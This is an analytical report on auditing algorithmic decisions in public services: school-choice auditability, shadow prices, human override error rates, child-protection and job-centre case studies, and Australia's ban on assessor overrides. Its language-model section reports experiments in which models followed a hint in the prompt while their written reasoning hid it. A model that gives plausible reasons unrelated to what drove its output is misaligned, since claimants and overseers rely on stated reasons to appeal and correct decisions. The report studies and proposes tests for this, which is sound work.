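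Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, turn this idea into a measure. Each applicant knows only their own reports and result. A group detects a departure from the rules if the group's results could not have come from the promised procedure, whatever everybody else reported. For each possible departure, take the smallest group that can detect it. The auditability index is the largest of these group sizes:

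index = max over departures (min size of a group that detects the departure).

The procedure's index is the worst case over all possible sets of applicants. An index of 2 means that some pair of applicants can always expose a departure. If there are N applicants and the index is N, some departures stay hidden unless every applicant contributes information.

In a shorter paper, Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, prove the results for three well-known procedures.

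| Procedure | How it works | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a fixed order from whatever is left | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance (the "Boston" mechanism) | Applicants apply to their first choice, then their second, and so on; each acceptance is final | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | As above, but a school can drop an applicant it has accepted when one with higher priority applies | N |

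The proof for serial dictatorship starts with the first person in the order whose result is wrong. Everyone earlier got the right place, so this person's proper place was still free when their turn came, and someone later in the order must have it. These two people can detect the error by comparing only their positions and preferences. In Newham's council housing, two people who had bid for the same home could similarly compare how long they had been in the priority group.

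Deferred acceptance is harder, as this example shows. Three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana wants North and then South, Ben wants South and then North, and Cara wants East. At North, Ben has the highest priority, then Cara, then Ana. At South, the order is Ana, Cara, Ben. All three should get their first choice, but the software sends Ana to South and Ben to North. Ana and Ben then discover that they would both like to swap, which looks like proof of an error.

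But suppose that Cara had put North first and East second. She would have pushed Ana out of North, Ana would have pushed Ben out of South, and Ben would have pushed Cara out of North and on to East. Ana and Ben would have ended up with the same places they actually received, so they can't prove an error without knowing Cara's list. The other two pairs have the same problem, because the third person might have listed the schools in the other order. With 1,000 applicants, even 999 of them together sometimes can't prove an error. According to Grigoryan and Möller, publishing the cut-offs, the whole allocation and everybody's preferences does not fix this if priority scores stay private.

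The index matters most when an auditor sees only some of the files. With an index of 2, an auditor who sees a random 30% of applicants has about a 9% chance (0.3²) of seeing both members of a given pair. With an index of N, some departures would escape even an auditor who saw 99% of applicants. An auditor with all the files can re-run any of these procedures, whatever the index. For example, auditors in Chicago examined more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals had not known the rules and others had broken them, though some of the failures may have been paperwork errors. In Boston, by contrast, a student's tutor found a mistake that the school district had missed.

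A high index does not necessarily make a procedure attractive to a corrupt official. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, count only departures that help at least one student and that every student could attribute to other people's choices. They also assume that everyone knows the priorities. By this measure, deferred acceptance does better than immediate acceptance, the reverse of Grigoryan and Möller's ranking. The swap between Ana and Ben shows one reason the measures can differ. It makes both of them worse off and helps nobody, so an official would have no motive for it, but a programming error could cause it. In Gothenburg in 2020, new school admissions software measured the distance to schools incorrectly and produced nearly 450 wrong assignments.

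Sirguiado and Xie also find that disclosure strongly affects how easily a procedure can be abused. If students see the whole assignment, nobody can use deferred acceptance to favour a student without being detected. If they see only their own places, which is closer to current practice, deferred acceptance becomes easier to abuse than top trading cycles, a procedure in which students in effect trade their priorities. Considerations other than ease of checking also matter. Many American districts moved to deferred acceptance from the early 2000s, possibly because it lets parents rank schools honestly without guessing how others will choose.

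An auditor can summarise a ranked list with two numbers, the lowest priority score that received the good and the highest that did not. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (Banerjee, Eichhorn and Kempe, 2023) describes such thresholds as important for auditing fairness. The correct figures for the five applicants are 71 and 69. If E replaces C, they become 55 and 71, which shows that an applicant received the good ahead of someone with a higher priority. When several categories have their own quotas, each category needs its own pair of numbers.

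This assumes that the facts behind the scores are true. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an authority needs to check only claims that could carry somebody across the cut-off. Suppose that each of the five scores includes four points for an unconfirmed claim. A and B would get packages even without those points, and E would get nothing even with them, so only C's and D's claims could change the outcome. If the agency checks C's claim first and finds it true, C stays at 71 and D can't pass 69, so the agency doesn't need to check the other four claims.

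In school simulations, this approach reduced the number of checks by 76.3% compared with checking every claim, without changing the results. Checking only the winners would not be enough, because a false claim by somebody who ends up with no place may already have pushed another student out of a school. The method also covers only claims that people make, so it would never find D's missing fall.

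### Optimisers

An optimiser may have no ranked list and no cut-off to publish. Suppose that an agency buys x packages of intensive care and y packages of ordinary care. Each costs one unit of money and the agency has 100 units. Its trained staff can handle 60 intensive packages at most. The agency values an intensive package at 3 and an ordinary one at 2, so the software solves this problem:

maximise 3x + 2y, with x + y ≤ 100, x ≤ 60, and neither x nor y below zero.

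The answer is x = 60 and y = 40, for a total of 260. If the agency had one more unit of money, it would buy another ordinary package, and the total would rise by 2. If the limit on intensive packages rose by one, it would replace an ordinary package with an intensive one, and the total would rise by 3 − 2 = 1. These increases are the shadow prices of the two limits. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich wanted to use such numbers as prices in economic planning.

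An auditor can use them to prove that the plan is optimal without re-running the software. Any plan's total can be rewritten as

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + 1x.

Since x + y is at most 100 and x is at most 60, the total is at most 2 × 100 + 1 × 60 = 260. The agency's plan reaches 260, so no permitted plan beats it. The auditor can also use the shadow prices to compare uses of money. Training enough staff for one more intensive package adds 1 to the total, while a unit of money adds 2, so the training is worth at most half a unit of money. If another district with the same scale of values has a shadow price of 5 for money, moving a little money there would do more good overall.

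An auditor can rely on each shadow price only over a certain range. For example, extra room for intensive care would have no value once all 100 packages were intensive. For indivisible goods, such as organs and flats, a simple price for each limit may not work at all. The plan and its prices also depend on valuing intensive care at 3 and ordinary care at 2. If ordinary care were really worth 3.5, the best plan would have no intensive packages.

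The shadow price of 1 is almost no help to someone who asked for intensive care and did not get it. It shows that a 61st intensive package would have added to the total, but not why this person did not get one of the 60. The optimiser chose only the numbers of packages, so the reason lies in some other rule or in an official's choice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, 2024) extends counterfactual explanations to problems of this kind and shows that one type takes about as long to compute as the original solution. One such explanation here is that the agency would buy more ordinary packages only if it valued each of them at more than 3. People who want ordinary care can dispute that number, but they would be disputing the agency's policy rather than the decision in any individual case.

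### Language models

A language model can write fluent reasons for whatever it recommends. These are much easier to read than a shadow price, but they may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process behind the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, since a persuasive explanation can leave out whatever influenced the model.

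*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models prompts containing a hint at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly towards the hint, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. A benefits file could easily contain such a hint. If a caseworker had written "probably quit again" at the top of an unemployment claim, the model might recommend refusal and cite only the employer's letter.

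An agency can test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors that a model gave as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim and gives as its reason that the claimant resigned without good cause. The tester alters the employer's letter so that the employer admits to cutting the claimant's hours. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. The tester should also delete the caseworker's note, which wasn't among the model's stated reasons, and see whether the recommendation changes. The tester should run each version many times.

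Such tests don't settle whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and different tests rest on different assumptions. Test results can vary between tasks and models, so an agency can't apply the rate of unfaithful reasons from someone else's experiment to the claims it handles. *Position* suggests training models to give more faithful reasons, which might help, but the agency would still have to test the result.

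An appeal depends on the stated reasons for a decision being the real ones, so software should be held to this standard even though officials also invent good reasons for decisions they made on instinct. If a claimant disproves the stated reason and the agency runs the file again, the model may recommend refusal again with a new reason, leaving the claimant no better off.

An agency should therefore not issue a model's stated reasoning as its official reasons just because someone clicked "approve". An official who reads the letter, checks the dates and reaches the same conclusion can adopt the text, because the reasons are then the official's own. It is more reliable to have the model only extract facts, such as the date and cause of a resignation, along with the passage that supports each one. A written rule then determines the decision from those facts. The model may still misread the letter,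 but the claimant can check each fact against its passage without knowing how the model works.

### What the claimant, the official and the auditor need

A claimant needs to find mistakes and judge whether an appeal could succeed. A single page could give D the itemised facts, the cut-off and a few counterfactuals. If D can't tell from the page that the fall is missing, the explanation is inadequate, even if it satisfies any legal right to one.

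The official who may override the score needs to know what it leaves out. For instance, D's itemised score doesn't show that D's partner is about to go into hospital. The official should see which facts the system used, how old they are and how often the system is wrong about similar people. The official needs this information before the decision, whereas D's page comes afterwards.

An auditor needs the code, the other applicants' files and enough cases to calculate error rates. A thousand letters like D's might each explain one decision without revealing a bias against one group. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* accepts that large-scale statistics, rather than explanations of individual decisions, are probably the best way to find systematic bias.

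One document can rarely serve all three purposes. The auditor's version contains C's medical history, which D has no right to see, and it would run to thousands of pages. D's version is too short for the auditor. The official could read D's page, but it includes counterfactuals to help D decide whether to appeal. An official who wants to help D and sees that three more points would be enough may start looking for reasons to add them.

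## What happens when officials may override

An official who adds three points to D's score may know about the fall or may just feel sorry for D. Whether letting officials override the system reduces an agency's errors depends on how often they change wrong outputs and how often they change right ones.

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that officials correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after overriding is

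e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, so its error rate e is 10%. If officials correct half of the errors, 50 remain. If they also wrongly overturn 5% of the 900 correct decisions, they add 45 errors, and the final error rate is 9.5%. If they wrongly overturn 6%, they add 54, and the final rate is 10.4%, which is higher than if they had overridden nothing.

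Overriding reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, so more than half of the overrides must be right. This gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and officials correct half of its errors, overriding reduces errors only if they spoil less than about 0.5% of the correct outputs. Where officials may not override, as in Australian home care and disability support, c and f are zero and the error rate stays at e.

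The formula counts every error equally, but an agency might accept a few more errors if officials remove the worst ones. It also treats each case separately, but when the number of care packages is fixed, an official who moves D above C changes two results, so an override can correct two errors or create two. An official who bypasses a whole queue, as can happen with donor organs, may affect many more people.

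Officials can override too rarely or too often. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers c. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes between doing nothing because the software raised no alarm and acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to ignore software after seeing it make mistakes, raises f.

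People may also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and reject it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), call this selective adherence. It can give one group a high c and another a high f. Bail decisions in Kentucky may be an example. Judges there received risk scores and, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

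### Child-protection hotlines

Some of the best evidence on overriding comes from child protection. Agencies can't investigate every report of abuse or neglect, so they have to choose which ones to investigate. In August 2016 Allegheny County gave its hotline staff software that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

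A fault in the software then put wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 reports up to December 2017. Staff overrode the software and did not investigate 43% of the cases it had marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases marked mandatory.

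These figures suggest that staff noticed something, but they pass the formula's test only if more than about 40% of all flags were wrong (17% divided by 43%). Otherwise, at least half of the overrides fell on correct flags. The real share of wrong flags was probably much lower than 40%, because most of the scores that staff saw were right or nearly right. However, overriding a correct score isn't always a mistake. Staff might reasonably decline to investigate a family with a correct score of 19 if an investigator had visited the month before.

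Staff were better at spotting risks the software had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Some of the recalculated scores may reflect facts recorded after the call, such as a change in the suspected perpetrator, which could make staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this mattered less than the fault itself.

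In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a rule that would investigate every child whom the software rated high-risk. The rule would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the software investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Their gap was smaller partly because they investigated fewer children than the rule would have, but the ratio between the two rates was also lower, at 1.16 rather than 1.36. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county introduced the software, so staff seem mainly to have prevented the score from widening it.

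A smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate. The researchers first reported that the software alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff with the software for 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, the figures were 48.4% for the software and 50.4% for staff, and the researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here because an investigation can change whether a child later enters foster care, one of the outcomes the software predicts.

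A newer study avoids much of this problem by measuring children's health instead. For 17 months from November 2020, a Colorado county showed staff a similar score for randomly chosen families and hid it for the rest. Teams of about five people discussed each report and could ignore the score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, followed 4,681 children and found that those in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, a result that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

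The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it, so the benefits didn't come from following the score. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complex reports.

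The trial compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, so it can't directly show whether the overrides were better than the software's own choices. It couldn't include a group in which the software decided alone, because state law requires investigations in some cases that the software might score low. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared, using assumptions that favoured the software. Staff with the score did better than the estimate, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is good evidence for giving experienced staff a score that they are free to ignore, but weaker evidence that their overrides improved on the software's choices.

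### Polish job centres and a chatbot in Los Angeles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, each with access to different kinds of help. The third profile covered about 30% of people, and job centres had little to offer them. Staff could override the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. If the software was wrong 10% of the time, staff corrected less than a tenth of its errors, even if every override was right.

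The override rate may leave out some cases in which staff changed the outcome. Niklas found in *Profiling the unemployed* that some staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and others adjusted it to what the client wanted. For example, one question was about the main obstacle to finding work, and staff had to match the client's reply to one of 22 options. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, staff were also advised to hide the questionnaire and its options from clients. An employee who was afraid to refuse a profile could have chosen a different option and got a different profile without recording an override. An auditor would find this harder to detect than an open refusal with a reason.

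A trial with a language model found the opposite problem. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that explains the rules of programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance to caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot's developer, Nava, reports that 125 caseworkers in the trial answered hypothetical questions from clients. Without the chatbot's suggestions, they got 49% right. When the suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate, their score rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. This is a large gain, but they would have got at least 96% by copying every suggestion.

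So the caseworkers must have rejected or overlooked many correct answers. They had reason to be careful, since the trial also showed some of them much less accurate suggestions, and a caseworker who doubts the chatbot can't always tell whether its suggestion is correct. But the caseworkers answered questions about programme rules and didn't decide real claims, so their results shouldn't be used to estimate f for officials who review a model's recommendation to refuse someone a benefit.

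### Does a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial software seem legitimate, giving the public a false sense of security, and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the software's errors. An agency that could not defend a fully automated system can adopt the same software, add an "approve" button, and describe its output as advice. Green would instead make institutional oversight the main safeguard, so that agencies would have to answer for their decision to use the software.

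*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that Poland's profiling software was officially only an advisory tool. This protected few people. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change the system. The government withdrew the software because the Constitutional Tribunal found, on procedural grounds, that it violated data-protection standards, not because staff had overridden it.

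Child protection provides the main evidence against Green. Staff in Allegheny corrected some wrong scores that a fully automated system would have acted on. In the Colorado trial, outcomes were better where people had both a score and full discretion. These results are enough to reject the claim that people can never oversee software, but Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can. Allegheny also partly supports his argument. Staff corrected individual cases, apparently without realising that the software was faulty, and it went on producing wrong scores. Somebody had to look at the whole system to find the fault.

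*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues instead that human oversight can mean many arrangements, and that their failures are often outside the overseer's control. It recommends that the law recognise which arrangements are effective and avoid scapegoating the overseer. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* argues that theories of oversight have not fully dealt with team decisions like those in Colorado.

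In a discussion at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Johann Laux described human overseers as sometimes the last line of defence within a system of risk management. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Green proposes. A last line of defence is useful if other safeguards come before it. If an agency has not tested its software and relies on a caseworker with 60 files a day to catch the errors, Green's criticism applies in full.

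Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states are increasingly using AI in safety-net programmes, partly to reduce caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. If a state cuts staff because the software saves time, the remaining officials may have too little time to check it. Laws requiring human oversight are now taking effect in several places, but they don't by themselves ensure that officials have that time.

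### What makes officials more likely to catch errors

Staff need time to review cases, and those in Poland mostly gave lack of time as their reason for not examining the profiles. Earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on software. It isn't clear how many minutes are enough. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each report, but several people shared the work, so one could look up the family's history while another took notes.

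Knowing what a score leaves out is of little use unless the official can find the missing facts. In Allegheny, staff heard the call and could open the original records, so they could see a family's history even when the software had counted it as zero. In Colorado, the agency deliberately limited the software to past records, and staff knew that it used nothing about the current report. Their training included the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a case the law required them to investigate whatever the score. More data might have made the software more accurate, but when people make the final decision, it can help if they know exactly what information the software leaves out.

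Experience of working without the software probably helps too. Allegheny's staff had made these decisions for years before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Services Australia's pension staff may be at a disadvantage because they have little practice in calculating by hand. An agency could give new staff some cases without a score, though this would take time and could make a few decisions worse.

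Rules and targets can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. Polish staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Accepting the profile seems to have carried no such risk, so it was the safe choice even for employees who thought the profile was wrong. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag, but not to investigate a child with a low score. Staff investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a mandatory flag before the software arrived, and 71% afterward. The approval rule may have caused some of that increase, but the study can't separate the rule's effect from the score's.

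An agency shouldn't remove every obstacle to overriding, because f matters as much as c. It could ask for a short reason whenever an official changes an output, and ask the same of a random sample of officials who accept one. Setting a minimum or maximum override rate would be a bad idea. If officials have to override at least 5% of cases, they will do so even in a month when the software was right about everyone.

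The agency also has to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people showed less automation bias when they expected to account for their decisions. But this seems likely to help only if officials have to account equally for accepting a bad output and for changing a good one. It is also unfair to blame someone for missing an error they did not have the time or records to find. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend adequate resources, interfaces people can understand, and structured ways for staff to report problems. Structured reporting would also have been useful in Allegheny, where a list of the scores that staff found odd might have led someone to the fault sooner.

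It may also help if officials record their own judgement before they see the output. Someone who has written "needs daily help, recent fall" is less likely to overlook that the fall is missing when they see a score of 69. In Colorado, somebody read the whole report aloud before the team saw the score, although the team didn't have to record a decision first. The trial used this order for everyone, so its results can't separate out the effect of the order. Recording a view first takes time, and people may become attached to their view and reject good advice. But it gives auditors a record of what the official thought without the software.

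### Measuring oversight

Many agencies could easily count their overrides, but they would learn very little from the count about whether officials are helping. Suppose two agencies each use software to decide 1,000 claims, and the software gets 100 wrong at each agency.

| | Agency 1 | Agency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 45 | 10 |
| Overrides that create an error | 5 | 40 |
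| Errors after overriding | 60 | 130 |

An override rate of 5% doesn't show how well officials correct the software's errors. To find out, someone has to work out the right answer in a sample of cases, preferably without knowing what the software or the official decided. The sample must include cases in which the official agreed with the software, because those include the errors that officials missed. Since overrides may be rare, auditors should sample them separately and then weight the results by how common each kind of case is.

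A low c does not prove automation bias, since an official working alone might have made the same mistake as the software. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which reports experiments on predicting incomes and reoffending, accounts for this by including a group that never sees the software's recommendations. The researchers count how often this group's predictions happen to match the wrong recommendations and differ from the right ones. Suppose officials working alone make the same error as the software in 30% of the cases it gets wrong, while officials who see its output accept 50% of its errors. Seeing the output then accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points, and the other 30 are mistakes that officials would have made anyway.

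In some trials, the same people decide each case first without the software and then with it, a design listed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026). This shows which answers people changed, but they also get a second look at every case and might have corrected some mistakes without any help. Assigning people at random to work with or without the software avoids this problem but requires more participants. With either design, the agency should repeat the measurement, because habits change. In Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as the 14-week pilot went on.

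An agency can also plant known errors. It copies some closed files, changes the system's output in some of them, and mixes them into officials' normal work. The share of planted errors that officials correct is an estimate of c, and the share of unaltered correct outputs that they change is an estimate of f. The errors should resemble real ones, such as leaving out a fall that appears in the evidence, so that officials must compare the file with the evidence to find them. An obvious error, such as giving an applicant's age as 300, only tests whether officials are paying attention. Some errors should favour the applicant and some should not, or officials will learn that the test covers only one kind of mistake.

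De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it would be unethical to show child-protection staff wrong scores in a randomised trial, so the accidental fault was especially informative. Planted files avoid this ethical problem if they concern nobody with a live claim and somebody removes them before a decision takes effect. When the resource is scarce, the agency must also keep invented applicants out of the ranking, because one who won a care package would displace a real person. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The agency should use the results to improve the arrangement before using them to discipline anyone. If most officials miss the same error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload.

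The number of test files an agency needs depends on what it wants to measure. If officials correct 25 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of c is 50%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to distinguish real oversight from the rate at the Polish job centres. The estimate of f has to be much more precise, because in the example at the start, with e at 10% and c at 50%, overriding stops helping when f passes 5.6%. To show that f is 5%, with a margin of half a point, an agency would need about 7,300 cases in which the system was right. Most of these could be real decisions, but somebody would still have to check them.

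## Australia's ban on overriding in home care and disability support

Forbidding officials to override a system prevents them from replacing its correct decisions with wrong ones, but also from correcting its errors. Australia's government accepted this trade-off on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, a national programme that pays for nursing, cleaning and other help so that older people can stay in their homes. Software decides how much funding each applicant gets and how urgent the case is, and the assessor who interviewed the applicant may not change either result.

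### How the Integrated Assessment Tool decides

The assessor asks about the person's health, mobility, memory and circumstances, and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place over the phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covers a Senate hearing on the tool.

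One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts the yearly amounts at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm assigns a priority, which affects how long the person waits.

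The funding algorithm works in three steps, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. It identifies what the person can do, considers how well existing help meets their needs, and adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others like it. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two steps but don't contain the regression equations used for the adjustment. These equations are weighted sums whose weights statisticians normally estimate from data. This part of the algorithm is closer to a learned score, although the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based".

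In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box, so independent experts could examine it. That may be true for experts who have the equations. Applicants did not have them, so even someone who had read all the Rules could not fully check their own level.

Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If D's fall appears only in the notes, it can't affect D's level, although it may affect the support plan that the assessor writes afterwards. The assessment delegate legally makes the decision. At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, and an official replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

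### How the department removed the override

Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* describes how, until November 2025, a clinical assessor gathered information and used judgement to approve a package of care. The department began developing the new tool in 2020 and tested it in 2022 on actors playing older people. Assessors could override the result in that trial.

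A three-month trial with real clients followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would operate alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before letting it affect funding. It did not review the modelling, and it treated whether the system could replace a human decision-maker as outside its scope. It also warned the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

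The department later used the trial to answer worries about the loss of clinical judgement. In its October 2025 talking points, it stressed that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. That is a reasonable amount of data for building a formula, but it doesn't show whether the formula gives people the right level. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by the opposition Nationals, claims that officials admitted in the Senate that the current algorithm had no live trial before launch. The source is partisan, but the claim is consistent with the limits Taylor Fry put on its review.

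Officials told the Senate that the government decided during the 2024–25 budget process to remove the override, but the department was still settling the details shortly before launch. On 14 October 2025 staff circulated a summary of the legal position on overriding, and they discussed example cases over the following week. The department has blacked out most of those cases. A new manual came out on 31 October, one day before the programme began. It allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use them to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

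The talking points describe this as a clarification, but one of the questions that officials prepared for begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", which seems more accurate. Another is whether assessors may override the result for First Nations people. The prepared answer is no, though assessors should consider culturally appropriate questionnaires.

The override button stayed in the software. An assessor who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and contact organisations whose assessors broke the guidance. The department believed the law required it to ban overrides, because section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level and does not allow a delegate to approve a different level.

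The ban also limits appeals. The government put the criteria into law instead of policy, which seems to bind the people who review decisions as well as those who make them. An applicant has 28 days to ask for a review and can win by showing that an answer was wrong, but probably not by showing that correct answers led to a bad result.

### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told senators that people with similar clinical needs used to get very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20% to 25% of packages were at level four, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He also said some people got more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old programme.

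The regional gap is serious evidence, because some regions' older or sicker populations would have to need far more care to explain it all. The unspent money is less convincing, because people may leave money unspent when no provider has a nurse to send. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports an MP's claim that the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, most of which fell under the new programme. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. That could also explain much of the earlier $4 billion.

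The government also has to consider cost. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026. If assessors moved a tenth of these people up one level, budgets would rise by about $207 million to $780 million a year. An assessor who has just spent two hours with a struggling applicant, and will never meet the others in the queue, has more reason to raise a level than to lower it.

Giving one person higher priority makes others wait longer, even if giving that person more funding doesn't, because the number of places is limited. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June. Aged Care Insite reports that the government has released 32,000 new places this financial year, after 83,000 the year before.

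But a consistent system can still be consistently wrong. Let b be the average error in a set of funding decisions and s² their variance, which measures how much they differ from one another. The average squared error is

b² + s².

Suppose someone needs level 5, and four assessors would choose levels 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their average error is zero, so their variance and their average squared error are both 0.5. An algorithm that always chooses level 4 has no variance, but its squared error is 1, so it does worse. If the assessors instead chose 3, 5, 5 and 7, their variance would be 2 and the algorithm would do better. The department's evidence about regions suggests that the variance among assessors, s², was large under the old system. The department also needs evidence about the algorithm's bias, b, but has published very little.

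### The case against the ban

According to the article in Hindustan Times, better evidence would come from assessing a large number of older people, recording the services they then received, and finding out whether those services produced good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support somebody with particular answers would need. The main concern in the article is that the algorithm may systematically give people, particularly those with cognitive, safety or complex care needs, less than experts would. If so, b in the formula above would be below zero.

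The article also argues that the errors in the tool's 11 questionnaires compound. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm combines the answers. When several questionnaires measure related things, their errors can partly cancel out. But if one wrong answer can keep a person out of a higher level regardless of the other answers, more questionnaires mean more chances of a wrong result. Nobody outside the department could tell which was the case while the equations were secret.

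The clearest example of a fault in the rule is motor neurone disease, which can destroy a person's ability to move and swallow within months. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. Assessors could presumably tell that these patients were getting worse quickly, but under the ban they could do little about it until the government changed the rules for everyone with that diagnosis. People with rarer diseases may wait longer for a similar exception.

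Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. She objects to how the tool is used, and many critics would keep it as advice. They need to show only that assessors can recognise some of the algorithm's errors without wrongly changing too many of its correct results, not that assessors are more accurate overall.

### What the review figures can show

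Both sides cite the number of people who have asked the department to review a decision.

| Since 1 November 2025 | April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | about 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | not given | 102 |

The April figures come from the Senate hearing and the June figures from Liao. The four June outcomes total 541, so 65 finalised requests are missing from the breakdown.

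By June, 22% of finalised requests appeared to have succeeded, up from 13% in April on the same basis. But more than half of the requests finalised by June ended without anyone deciding whether the original decision was right. Reviewers are known to have decided 224 requests, and they changed the original decision in 132 of them, an overturn rate of 59%. If they also decided the 65 missing requests, the rate could be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

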